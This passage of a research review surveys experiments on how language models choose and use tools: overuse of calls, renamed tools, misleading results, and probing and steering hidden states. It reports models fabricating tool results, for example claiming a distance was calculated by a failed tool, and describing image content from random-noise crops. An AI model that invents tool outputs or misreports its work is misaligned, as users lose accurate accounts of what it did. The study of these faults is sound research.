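Claude Opus 4 clearly went against the trend in the pairwise comparison, and o4-mini did so very narrowly. These two models also gained the most accuracy from Python, accounting for more than four fifths of the total rise, while the other five gained 1.3 points on average. So the study gives little support to the idea that large gains in accuracy come with worse reasoning. On the other measures, though, both models did worse with Python, and Claude Opus 4's score for individual steps fell from 77.9% to 57.8%.

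These results depend heavily on automatic judges. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and a judge may rate a long derivation higher than a short program even when both are sound. The averages for missing steps and for individual steps may also be slightly biased against Python. Any extra problems a model solves with Python are probably harder, and its reasoning on them may be weaker for that reason. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, and found that 54% used Python in place of a necessary argument. They had picked the most suspicious solutions, so this figure doesn't show how common the fault is overall.

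The gap in reasoning quality widened as the number of calls rose. More calls may weaken the reasoning, but harder problems probably also lead to more calls. An experiment with GPT-4.1 gives better evidence that the fault comes from how the model uses Python. The team added a sentence to the prompt telling it to treat code only as a source of hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the new solutions better than the earlier ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the level without Python. Further training on pairs of good and bad solutions did better, with the new solutions rated better 58.2% of the time and accuracy rising to 27.6%.

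### Calls that a model does not need

Most of the competition problems were hard enough to justify some help. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied easier problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. A question counted as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly at least four times, and as complex otherwise. Each model then answered the questions again with tools it could choose to use.

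| Models | Simple: without tools | Simple: with tools | Complex: without tools | Complex: with tools | Calls per question, simple / complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.42 / 1.57 |
| General open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 / 0.93 |

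Tools helped the frontier models a great deal on complex questions and hurt them on simple ones. But the models made almost as many calls on questions they could already answer as on those they couldn't (last column), so they were not good at judging when they needed help.

The way Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions exaggerates both effects on accuracy. Some questions counted as simple because the model had been lucky in its eight attempts, and it would probably have done worse on those in a second round even without tools. It would probably also have improved on some of the complex questions, where it had been unlucky. A second round without tools would have shown how much of the change was due to luck.

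The calls may also have caused only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 made one call for every ten simple questions, yet its score on them fell by 4.3 points. If the calls alone caused this, nearly half of the answers that involved a call would have had to change from right to wrong. The longer prompt, or a change in how the model set out its answers, probably contributed.

A second experiment largely removes the problem of luck by having models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, which gives a precise estimate of how often each model is right on its own. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even where it was almost always right without help. On questions they almost never answered correctly alone, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly treated these questions as solved. Missed calls are more serious than needless ones, which mostly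 waste time and money.

### How rewards encourage needless calls

Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. If attempts with tool calls succeed slightly more often over the whole set of problems, this training can make calls more likely in general, including on problems where they add nothing. In the training run the researchers followed, the number of rounds with tool calls rose by 65%.

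They then changed the reward to also account for efficiency. Tool calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, which may differ in many ways besides their rewards. In a separate experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers that used few calls, based on what it could already do alone. Overuse fell by 83% and accuracy rose by 3%.

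Much of the overuse therefore seems to be a habit that developers can train out. But these experiments used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a model's ability without tools is easy to measure. Estimating how often a model should search the web or reread a file is harder.

### Unsuitable tools and unused ones

A model can also make a call when none of its tools can help. On a standard test that offers only irrelevant tools, the frontier models that Zeng and colleagues examined correctly refrained about 80% of the time, and open models about 63%. Verma's results, described earlier, varied even more between three small models. A user who asks for a train time and gets a currency conversion may notice the mistake, but it is harder to spot when the unsuitable tool returns something plausible.

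*Tycho* (2026) reports the opposite case on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Its system gives models access to a builder, which writes a program that represents how the game works. Under one policy, two GPT-6.2 models used the builder and two Claude models did not, so for Claude this repeated the condition without a builder. Under another policy, which presumably did not leave the decision to the model, the Claude models needed 6% to 14% fewer actions than with direct reasoning. They may therefore have missed a modest benefit by not using the builder, although they did write their own search programs. The policies also differed in more than access to the builder, so the reduction can't be attributed to the builder alone.

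Scores on the same benchmark can depend heavily on the software around a model. Under the official test conditions, the best verified score among models released up to June 2026 was 1.52%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, two systems built by outside developers scored 98.97% and 99.86%. People score 100%. The difference can't be attributed to tools alone, because the systems may also differ in their models, instructions and memory. Memory alone could matter a lot in a game that takes many moves, and since September the organisers have also reported scores from a harness that preserves a model's reasoning between requests.

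### Calling a tool when the task requires one

On the first mark of competence, the models in these experiments did only moderately well. Frontier models gained almost 30 points on questions they usually got wrong without tools, so they almost certainly made many useful calls. But they called tools nearly as often when they didn't need them, and sometimes failed to call one when they did. Zeng and colleagues' training experiments suggest that training can improve the timing of calls, at least in mathematics. Those experiments can't show whether the original models had no information about their own limits or had it but didn't use it when calling tools. Settling that would require measurements inside the model.

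## Experiments that change a tool's name, description or result

Suppose a model has a tool named "get_weather" and calls it whenever a user asks about the temperature. An experimenter can test whether the model relies on the name or the description by renaming the tool "Tool_c3d8" and keeping the description the same. If the model still calls the tool, the description was enough, and if it stops, it needed the name. Other experiments keep the name and change what the tool does, or change only what it returns.

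These experiments distinguish competence from mimicry better than experiments that withhold a tool. Taking away a calculator makes a task harder, so a lower score is expected. Renaming the calculator makes the task no harder for a model that relies on the description, so a lower score shows that the model depended on the name. A passing score is less conclusive, because the model may be using another cue that the experimenters left in place, such as a keyword in the description.

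### Random names and altered descriptions

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, ran tests of this kind on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, and replaced the places' real names and phone numbers with invented ones so that the model could not answer from memory. A typical question gives a phone number and asks where the place is, which takes one call to find the place's name and another to find its coordinates. They trained one copy to imitate recorded solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting.

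The team then tested both copies on 880 new questions, usually changing one tool at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the changed tools.

| Change | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Name replaced by a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Name replaced by a random identifier | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
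| Familiar name, but the tool no longer does the job | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| New rule for calculating ticket prices | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Order of the lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Giving a tool a random name lowered the score of the imitation-trained copy by 17 points and that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning by only five. These averages cover all 880 questions, many of which did not need the renamed tool, so the losses on the affected questions must be larger. The model already depended on names before either kind of training, when a random name reduced its much lower score by about a quarter. The reduction was about a fifth after imitation training and 6% after reinforcement learning.

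Adding a "1" to one tool's name, making it "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", lowered the imitation-trained copy's score to 67%, while adding "the" to the distance tool's name had almost no effect. Both changes had very little effect on the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Familiar names with new descriptions were harder. For example, under its new description, the coordinates tool always returned the location of the Eiffel Tower, and a tool with an unfamiliar name did the original job. Imitation training raised the rate at which the model still called the old tool from about 4% to 18%. After reinforcement learning the rate was again about 4%, but accuracy still fell by 23 points. In the coordinates example, the copy trained with reinforcement learning almost never called the old tool, but it also made fewer calls per question than usual. It seems to have taken in enough of the description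 to avoid the old tool without reliably finding the new one.

The rule that changed was for a tool that returned discounted ticket prices. The adult price was half the original in training and a tenth in the test. In one run, the imitation-trained copy noted the new rule and wrote the correct division, 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets, gives 94, so the model could repeat the new description and still calculate with a number from its training.

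Reinforcement learning gave no such protection when the team reversed the order of the lookups, so that a search by name returned a phone number instead of coordinates. Both copies lost about half their accuracy and often followed the order they had learned. Reinforcement learning helped mostly with following one changed description, and much less with planning a new sequence of calls.

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declined as training went on. Their tables support this for reinforcement learning, where altering the tool descriptions lowered accuracy by about six points early in training and by 23 at the end. Under imitation learning, the drop stayed at a little over 30 points, while accuracy rose both with and without the altered descriptions.

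Larger models still performed well with meaningless tool names when the descriptions were specific. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about 11 databases into tasks for agents. In one version, each question had a dedicated tool with its own description. In two others, the agent had to combine several more general tools, such as "filter_data" and "sort_data". The team replaced every tool name with a label such as "func_17", made the argument names equally uninformative, and tested four models, including GPT-4o. Performance fell by about 3% with the dedicated tools, but almost to zero with the general ones.

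Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to documentation, since a description of "filter_data" can't indicate which questions it helps to answer. The general tools also required about three calls per question instead of one, which gave the agents more chances to make mistakes. Even with the original names, the agents completed only 5% to 17% of the tasks that used general tools, compared with 32% to 50% for dedicated tools, so they had little performance to lose. The 3% loss is therefore more informative, because it shows that these models could choose among many tools largely by description.

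### Error messages with and without instructions

A competent system also adjusts to what a tool returns. Lv and colleagues made a tool fail in several ways and recorded how often each copy of their model still reached the right answer. The first row gives baseline scores, with a working tool and a spare one that did the same job.

| What the tool returned | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
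| A normal result | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| Nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| A message that the tool was unavailable | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| The same message, with the name of a substitute | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| A message with the argument value to use instead | 57.6% | 83.7% |

The imitation-trained copy scored between 55% and 58% whatever the tool returned, so the instructions in the messages barely helped it. In one run, the distance tool returned an error with an instruction to set the "mode" argument to 3. The model acknowledged the new mode, made up an explanation of what it meant, and looked up a phone number instead of repeating the call. The copy trained by reinforcement learning recovered completely when the message named a substitute, but lost more than 20 points when it had to find the substitute itself.

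The recorded solutions contained only calls that worked, whereas reinforcement learning had exposed the model to its own failed calls. This could explain the whole difference. A further experiment suggests that it explains much of it, and that imitation can teach much of what was missing if the examples are more varied. The team changed the imitation data so that 30% of the examples included renamed tools, error messages or impossible tasks. For the ticket-price tool, which altered descriptions had harmed most, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 50% to 4%.

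However, the model learned a fairly narrow skill from each kind of example. Examples with error messages greatly improved its response to redirection, but it still declined impossible tasks only 1.7% of the time. Examples of impossible tasks raised that rate to 99.2% but did little for redirection. If the model had learned more generally what it means for a tool to fail, each kind of example would presumably have improved both skills.

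### Tracing a tool's effect on the answer

Changing a tool's result can also show whether a model's answer depends on the tool at all. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six open models that answer questions about photographs and can zoom in on part of the picture. Their analysis starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the photograph and question straight to the answer, because a model can often answer without zooming. A longer path shows how the tool is supposed to help, running from the photograph and question through the zoom request and the enlarged crop to the answer.

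Another arrow goes directly from the zoom request to the answer, bypassing the crop. A model that has written "let's zoom in to confirm that the glove is rubber" may become more likely to answer "rubber" whatever the crop contains. Accuracy alone cannot separate this effect from real use of the picture, so the team intervened in three ways: removing the tool, replacing every crop during a run with a random part of the same photograph, and replacing a single crop while holding the preceding text fixed.

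The results below are for V*, a test with 191 multiple-choice questions about small details. For the last column, when a model had used all 12 of its calls, the team told it to answer immediately.

| Model | No tool | Working tool | Random crops | Runs that reached the call limit with random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | not tested |
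| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% |

DeepEyes called the tool about once per question, but its score stayed the same whether the tool worked, returned random crops or was missing. When asked what a glove was made of, it zoomed in and received an image of random noise. It then wrote that the glove "has a smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber". This model would have appeared extremely robust on a test that measured only resistance to bad results. Another model, Thyme, was just as stable because it called a tool on only about one question in ten.

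Mini-o3, by contrast, evidently used what the tool returned and noticed at least some of the errors. When it received the wrong part of the glove photograph, it wrote that it had missed the glove and tried again. Its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and most runs reached the limit without an answer, which explains part of the collapse in its score. But even when forced to answer, it got only 36.6% right, less than half its score without the tool. It could not fall back on the original photograph, although the photograph was still in its context and it could in principle have ignored the crops.

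Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's collapse in score came from runs that ended without an answer. The model did better when the fault was obvious, scoring 61.8% when every crop was completely black, twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original photograph.

The replacement of single crops gives a measure of how much each picture contributed. For every call, the team compared the model's preference for the correct answer in three situations:

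```
g = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

gain with the real crop    = g(after real crop)   − g(before call)
gain with a random crop    = g(after random crop) − g(before call)

contribution of the image  = g(after real crop) − g(after random crop)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 0.30 before the call, 0.75 after the real crop and 0.50 after a random one. The real crop raised *g* by 0.45, but a random crop raised it by 0.20, so the content of the real crop contributed 0.25. In the real data, DeepEyes gained 0.41 on average with real crops and 0.36 with random ones, so the content contributed only 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.20 with real crops and almost nothing with random ones, so nearly all of its gain came from the content. Mini-o3 was in between, gaining 0.11 with real crops and 0.05 with random ones.

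The gains with random crops may arise because a model trained to answer after zooming gives clearer preferences at the point where it normally answers, rather than because making a call strengthened its opinion. This explanation applies less to the image's contribution, which is measured by comparing two points after the same call.

Most of the benefit came from a minority of runs. Wang and colleagues counted a run as effective if at least one crop helped, the model was not already nearly certain at the start, and it stopped promptly. By this standard, 8% of DeepEyes' runs, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's were effective. Many of the other runs contained needless calls. Like Zeng and colleagues, the team suspects that rewarding only the final answer encourages such calls, but did not test this by training models with different rewards.

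### When wrong results are worse than no results

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an agent with the same prompt, permitted actions and number of steps. After each call, the agent received correct information, misleading information or none. Wrong results will lower a score, and the version with no information shows whether the agent would have done better without the tool.

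| Task | Model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, checking claims against Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

All scores are out of 100. The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers. In every row, the agent scored much lower with misleading results than with no results. GPT-4o gained 13 points from a working search tool and lost 50 from a misleading one.

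Running out of steps probably caused part of this loss, as it did for Mini-o3. With misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps. The 11% accuracy on FEVER is also below what guessing would give, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable answer. An agent can run out of steps without having accepted the wrong pages as true.

The misleading pages came from other articles supplied with the same question, so an agent could often have noticed that they weren't the pages it had requested. More plausible pages hurt performance almost as much, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 9.5. The calculator's errors were harder to notice, because it shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong number if the agent repeated the calculation. Few people would catch that without doing the calculation themselves, so this test measures dependence on the calculator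 more than poor judgement.

Agents recovered well if the misleading information stopped. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search went wrong, compared with 44.8 when every result was correct. GPT-4o also did much better after one bad result than after a continuous series of them.

Warning the model in the prompt that its tools might be unreliable helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting a search result only if repeated searches agreed. At high rates of corruption, this removed nearly all the bad results for Qwen2.5-7B, but its answers improved only modestly because it then had to rely on what it already knew. The same check made Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA without search results, perform worse. Qwen2.5-7B also failed more often on runs where its early text was longer and contained more hedging.

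### One wrong argument

A tool can also return accurate information about the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value. For example, if the model requested the weather in London, the tool might receive "Manchester" and return the weather there. Gurram then compared this run with one in which the same model did the same task without interference.

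Over 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. In 286 pairs only the altered run failed, and in 47 only the normal run did. Results vary from run to run, as in those 47 pairs, so some of the 286 might have failed even without the alteration. The error rate rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%, in the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid.

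In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never corrected the mistake by repeating the call with the right value, although the arguments it had written itself were correct in almost all of these cases. Some of these errors may have been impossible to notice, since a temperature in Manchester looks like a temperature in London unless the result names the city. But the substituted value appeared in 22% of the answers that followed an altered call without errors. The model could only have got that value from the tool, so in at least those cases the mismatch was in its context.

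The size of the effect depended heavily on how Gurram scored the answers. The main figures come from a program that checked which calls the agent made, with which arguments, and whether the values in its answer matched the correct results. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs and found that errors rose by only 2.5 points, while a simple comparison of words showed a slight fall. Both methods relied on reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the answer, so an invented temperature could match them as well as a real one.

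The wrong argument sharply raised most models' error rates, by 33 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 34 for o3-mini, though only 35 pairs tested o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost unaffected, with error rates of 94.9% and 95.4%. It executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Like DeepEyes, it seemed resistant to bad tool results because its answers did not depend on them.

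### Results that no tool returned

Some models fabricated tool results, presenting answers as coming from a tool that never ran. Gurram looked for this in the altered runs of 13 models and found rates ranging from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These figures are minimums, because the detection rules missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

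The harness caused much of this. It required models to write each action as plain text and gave them no signal to stop afterwards, so a model could write an action and continue straight to a final answer. The harness then accepted the final answer and discarded the action without executing it, even though the request was often reasonable. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs without a tool call.

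A harness that stops the model at the end of each call and inserts the real result would prevent most such cases. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with the model's built-in function-calling format. Gurram's prompt also left out the tools' schemas, and adding them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in normal runs from 28.2% to 54.5%. The fabrication rates are therefore poor predictors of how these models behave in a well-built product.

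The models still differed greatly within the same harness, so the software can't explain everything. Models also fabricate results when the harness works correctly. In one test by Lv and colleagues, the distance tool returned a message saying it was unavailable, and there was no substitute. The imitation-trained model wrote that it had calculated the distance with the tool and gave 10,343.2 metres. The copy trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged the failure, but on one run it assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. On another it correctly replied that it could not calculate the distance. Training had rewarded correct answers to questions that always had one, so the model had no practice at saying it could not answer.

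### Choosing by function, using results and recovering

The models in these experiments are smaller or older than the frontier models of late 2026. The experiments on image tools, responses to error messages, and imitation versus reinforcement learning used only open models with four to eight billion parameters. The tests of meaningless names, misleading searches and fabricated results included GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, but the search test used only 100 questions for it. The experiment with wrong arguments covered mostly small commercial models, along with DeepSeek-V3. Newer models may do much better, but Ronacher saw Claude models add fields to an unfamiliar editing tool, which suggests that familiarity still matters in stronger systems.

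Some of these models could choose a tool by its function rather than its name. When every tool had a specific description, GPT-4o and the other large models did almost as well with labels like "func_17" as with meaningful names, and after training even a small model depended little on names. Vague descriptions and changed sequences of calls hurt performance much more. Developers can therefore make a model look more competent, and the system more reliable in practice, by writing clear descriptions.

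Most of the models did use what their tools returned. Misleading results caused large losses, which would not have happened if the models had ignored those results. DeepEyes is the clearest exception, and it shows that a fluent description of a result is weak evidence that the result affected the answer.

Recovery was the weakest of these abilities. Models could follow an explicit instruction to use another tool, and they often recovered from a single bad search, but they seldom noticed when a plausible result answered the wrong question. Responsiveness to results makes this problem worse, because the model will also rely on bad results unless it can tell them from good ones. The harness can help because it has a record of both the user's request and the arguments the tool received. Gurram suggests comparing the two, which would catch a request for London that reached the tool as Manchester,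 even if the model missed it.

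## What the model's internal activity shows about tool choice

Researchers can't tell from transcripts whether the models Zeng and colleagues tested lacked information about their own limits or had it and didn't use it. But with an open model, they can record and change the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a revised list, called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the response. In many formats, that token is either the marker that opens a tool call or the start of ordinary text.

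A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's hidden states. Researchers label the hidden states from many prompts, for example as "needs a tool" or "needs no tool", and fit a weight to each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

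A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, when a model is given a sum with very long numbers, its hidden states reflect those numbers. A probe can learn that long numbers predict wrong answers, even if nothing in the model links a number's length to the chance of error.

To find out what information a model uses to choose a tool, researchers have to change its internal activity. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add to the hidden state a chosen direction, which is a list of numbers of the same length. Adding any direction can disrupt a model if the magnitude is large enough, so a good experiment also tries random directions of the same magnitude.

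### One verb and the decision to call

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on programming tasks with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The model had one tool, which wrote text to a file. Each task came in two versions that differed by a single word. The model began a tool call when asked to "write" or "save" a function, and an ordinary reply when asked to "discuss" or "explore" it. The team kept only pairs that showed this contrast, so the perfect split is partly a result of selection. They used 300 pairs to develop their method and 200 to test it.

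They first copied the hidden state at the end of the "write" prompt into the run on the matching "discuss" prompt. At layer 24 of 36, this made the model begin a call in every test pair. They then calculated what they call the tool-call vector, the average difference between the two versions at that layer:

```
v = average over 300 pairs of [ h("write" prompt) − h("discuss" prompt) ]

to add the vector:     h("discuss" prompt) + v
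to remove the vector:  h("write" prompt) − v

h = hidden state at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt
```

As an invented example, suppose hidden states had only two entries. In one task, the state is (5, 1) with "write" and (2, 1) with "discuss". In another, it is (6, 3) with "write" and (2, 3) with "discuss". Subtracting the "discuss" state from the "write" state in each task gives (3, 0) and (4, 0), which average to (3.5, 0). The second entry cancels out because it differs between tasks but not between verbs.

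Adding the vector made the model begin a call on every "discuss" prompt in the test set, and removing it prevented a call on every "write" prompt. As a control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of "discuss" prompts and prevented 2.3% of calls on "write" prompts. Gong and colleagues then tried the vector on other kinds of request.

| Test of the vector from the coding tasks | Text replies that became calls | Calls that became text replies |
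|---|---|---|
| New coding tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without an action verb | not tested | 93.1% |

The second row is a fairly easy test, because the prompts had the same layout as the coding tasks and the team adjusted the vector's length for each kind of tool. The third row used much less similar conversations, simulated support calls to a telephone company with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. The vector still had an effect, since a random one changed 0% of text replies and 1.5% of calls. But the model still made most calls after the vector was removed, so other influences in a long conversation must also keep it calling tools.

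Gong and colleagues repeated the work with six other open models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and calculated a new vector for each. In the long conversations, Qwen3-14B's vector suppressed 97% of calls, far more than Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3.5-4B's vector turned only 7.5% of text replies into calls, even though the team had derived it from conversations with the same telephone company.

Suppressing a call is also weaker evidence than producing one, because a disturbance can easily stop a call by accident. On requests without an action verb, a random vector at 1.5 times the usual strength stopped 16.2% of Qwen3-8B's calls but 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

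The experiments with Qwen3-8B also show that information can be present in a model's early layers before it affects the decision to call a tool. A probe at the end of the prompt distinguished the two kinds of verb from layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. Yet the two versions hardly differed along the tool-call vector in the first fifteen layers, and the difference rose sharply only between layers 20 and 23.

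### A default to call

Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt itself makes calling a tool the model's default, and that words such as "discuss" suppress the call, rather than "write" creating a signal for it. Their prompt had a sentence permitting the model to call functions, the tool's schema, and an instruction showing the format for a call. They removed these parts in turn and measured the average probability that the model's first token would open a call, including for neutral requests with verbs such as "consider" and "handle".

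| What the prompt contained | Neutral request | Request to discuss, review or study |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, schema and call format | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Permission and schema | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Permission and call format | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |

With only the format instruction, the model almost always began a call, even though the prompt described no tools. Adding the schema made the model much more responsive to the wording of the request. Even with the full prompt, it made no calls in reply to a greeting, an empty message or an unrelated question, so its default of calling a tool depended on having a task.

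To study the suppression, the team broke the activity of layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. Features that were more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for about two thirds of the measured contributions. One of them responded most strongly to requests to discuss or explore, and its effect on the model's output was linked to words such as "none" and "nothing". Switching off five of the suppressing features raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while switching off random features had almost no effect.

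This supports the idea of suppression, but the five features accounted for only about 9% of the difference along the tool-call vector. Verbs such as "write" also had their own effect, raising the call rate from 87% with neutral verbs to 100%.

Requests to review code led to a call 4% of the time when the only tool was "write_file", and every time when it was "submit_review". The model therefore takes the available tool into account, rather than simply treating "review" as a word that forbids calls. But it may only be matching the word "review" in the request to the same word in the tool's name. Renaming the tool and describing it clearly would test this.

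### Switching from one tool to another

Inside the model, the decision to call a tool seems partly separate from the choice of which tool to call. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering along a direction in the model's internal activity moved the rate of tool calls from near zero to near 100% in five models. In one test, stronger steering raised the rate from 7% to 82% while largely preserving the choice of a suitable tool.

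In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a tool. They averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool. Subtracting the average for a weather tool from the average for a news tool, for example, gave a direction for steering the model from the weather tool to the news tool. The prompt already contained the opening of a call, so the model only had to write the tool's name.

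The main test used 15 tools, which makes 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and steering in random directions switched the tool in no more than three of the 210. Most targets were deliberately unsuitable for the request, so these figures measure how reliably steering changes the tool named, not whether it improves the choice.

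Much of this effect may be superficial. Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer, where the change affects only the first token the model writes. Four of their tools had names beginning with "get", and no model could be steered from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both begin with the same token. This limit made steering impossible for 45 pairs. Forcing the model to begin with the target tool's first token worked at least as well as steering.

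Steering in the middle layers did more than raise the score of the target tool's name. In the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, their direction switched more calls in those layers than a direction designed only to raise that score. When they removed the part of their direction that raised the names' scores, steering in the middle layers still produced at least 92% of the switches, but steering at the last layer produced almost none. The model seems to represent something about the choice of tool before it selects a word.

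The team's attempt to read the choice of tool, rather than change it, was less encouraging. They predicted the right tool for a request by finding the tool whose average hidden state was closest to the model's. A sentence encoder, a separate program that turns a sentence into numbers representing its meaning, identified the right tool about as well from the request alone. On a harder test with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75%, while the readings from the three models ranged from 43% to 77%. Accurate readings may therefore show only that hidden states reflect what a request is about, which they must do for the model to answer it at all.

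Wu and colleagues tested whether their reading of a model's internal activity followed the model's own choice of tool or only the request. Reordering the list of tools leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes the model's choice. In those cases, a method that relied only on the request would match the model's actual choice no more often than its choice under the other order. Only Gemma 3 4B gave clear evidence that the reading followed the model's own choice, with 172 matches to the actual choice and 75 to the other. The counts were 76 to 76 for Qwen 3 4B and 92 to 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama result did not pass the test the team had set in advance.

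The team also tried replacing the calls that looked least certain with the tool indicated by the reading, but accuracy fell on every model they tested.

### Whether models "already know" when they need a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states contain information about its need for a tool. They wrote tasks of 15 kinds, including arithmetic, factual questions and predicting a program's output. They labelled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it without one. They then trained a probe on 900 tasks to predict this label from the hidden states, and tested it on 2,250 others. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

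In a practical test, the team used the probe to choose a sentence to place at the start of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but results varied, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by nearly ten points.

The probe also did better than asking the model whether it could manage without tools. When Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, at about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the question. They conclude that models have the knowledge to decide when to use tools but fail to act on it. But the probe was trained on 900 examples of what each model got right and wrong, so it may have learned to recognise some of the tasks a model would fail even if the model itself could not.

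The tasks also make such prediction fairly easy. Easy tasks include 20 + 20 and the capital of France, while hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented places. The probe did nearly as well within each level of difficulty, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it could still have learned which kinds of task a model tends to fail. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out surface cues to difficulty. When they applied a probe trained on their tasks to six existing sets of factual questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, which is still well above chance, so part of what the probe learned carries over.

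### The gap between need and action

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of need. Four small models each answered every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. The models then answered again with a calculator or a search tool available. They called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did need, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

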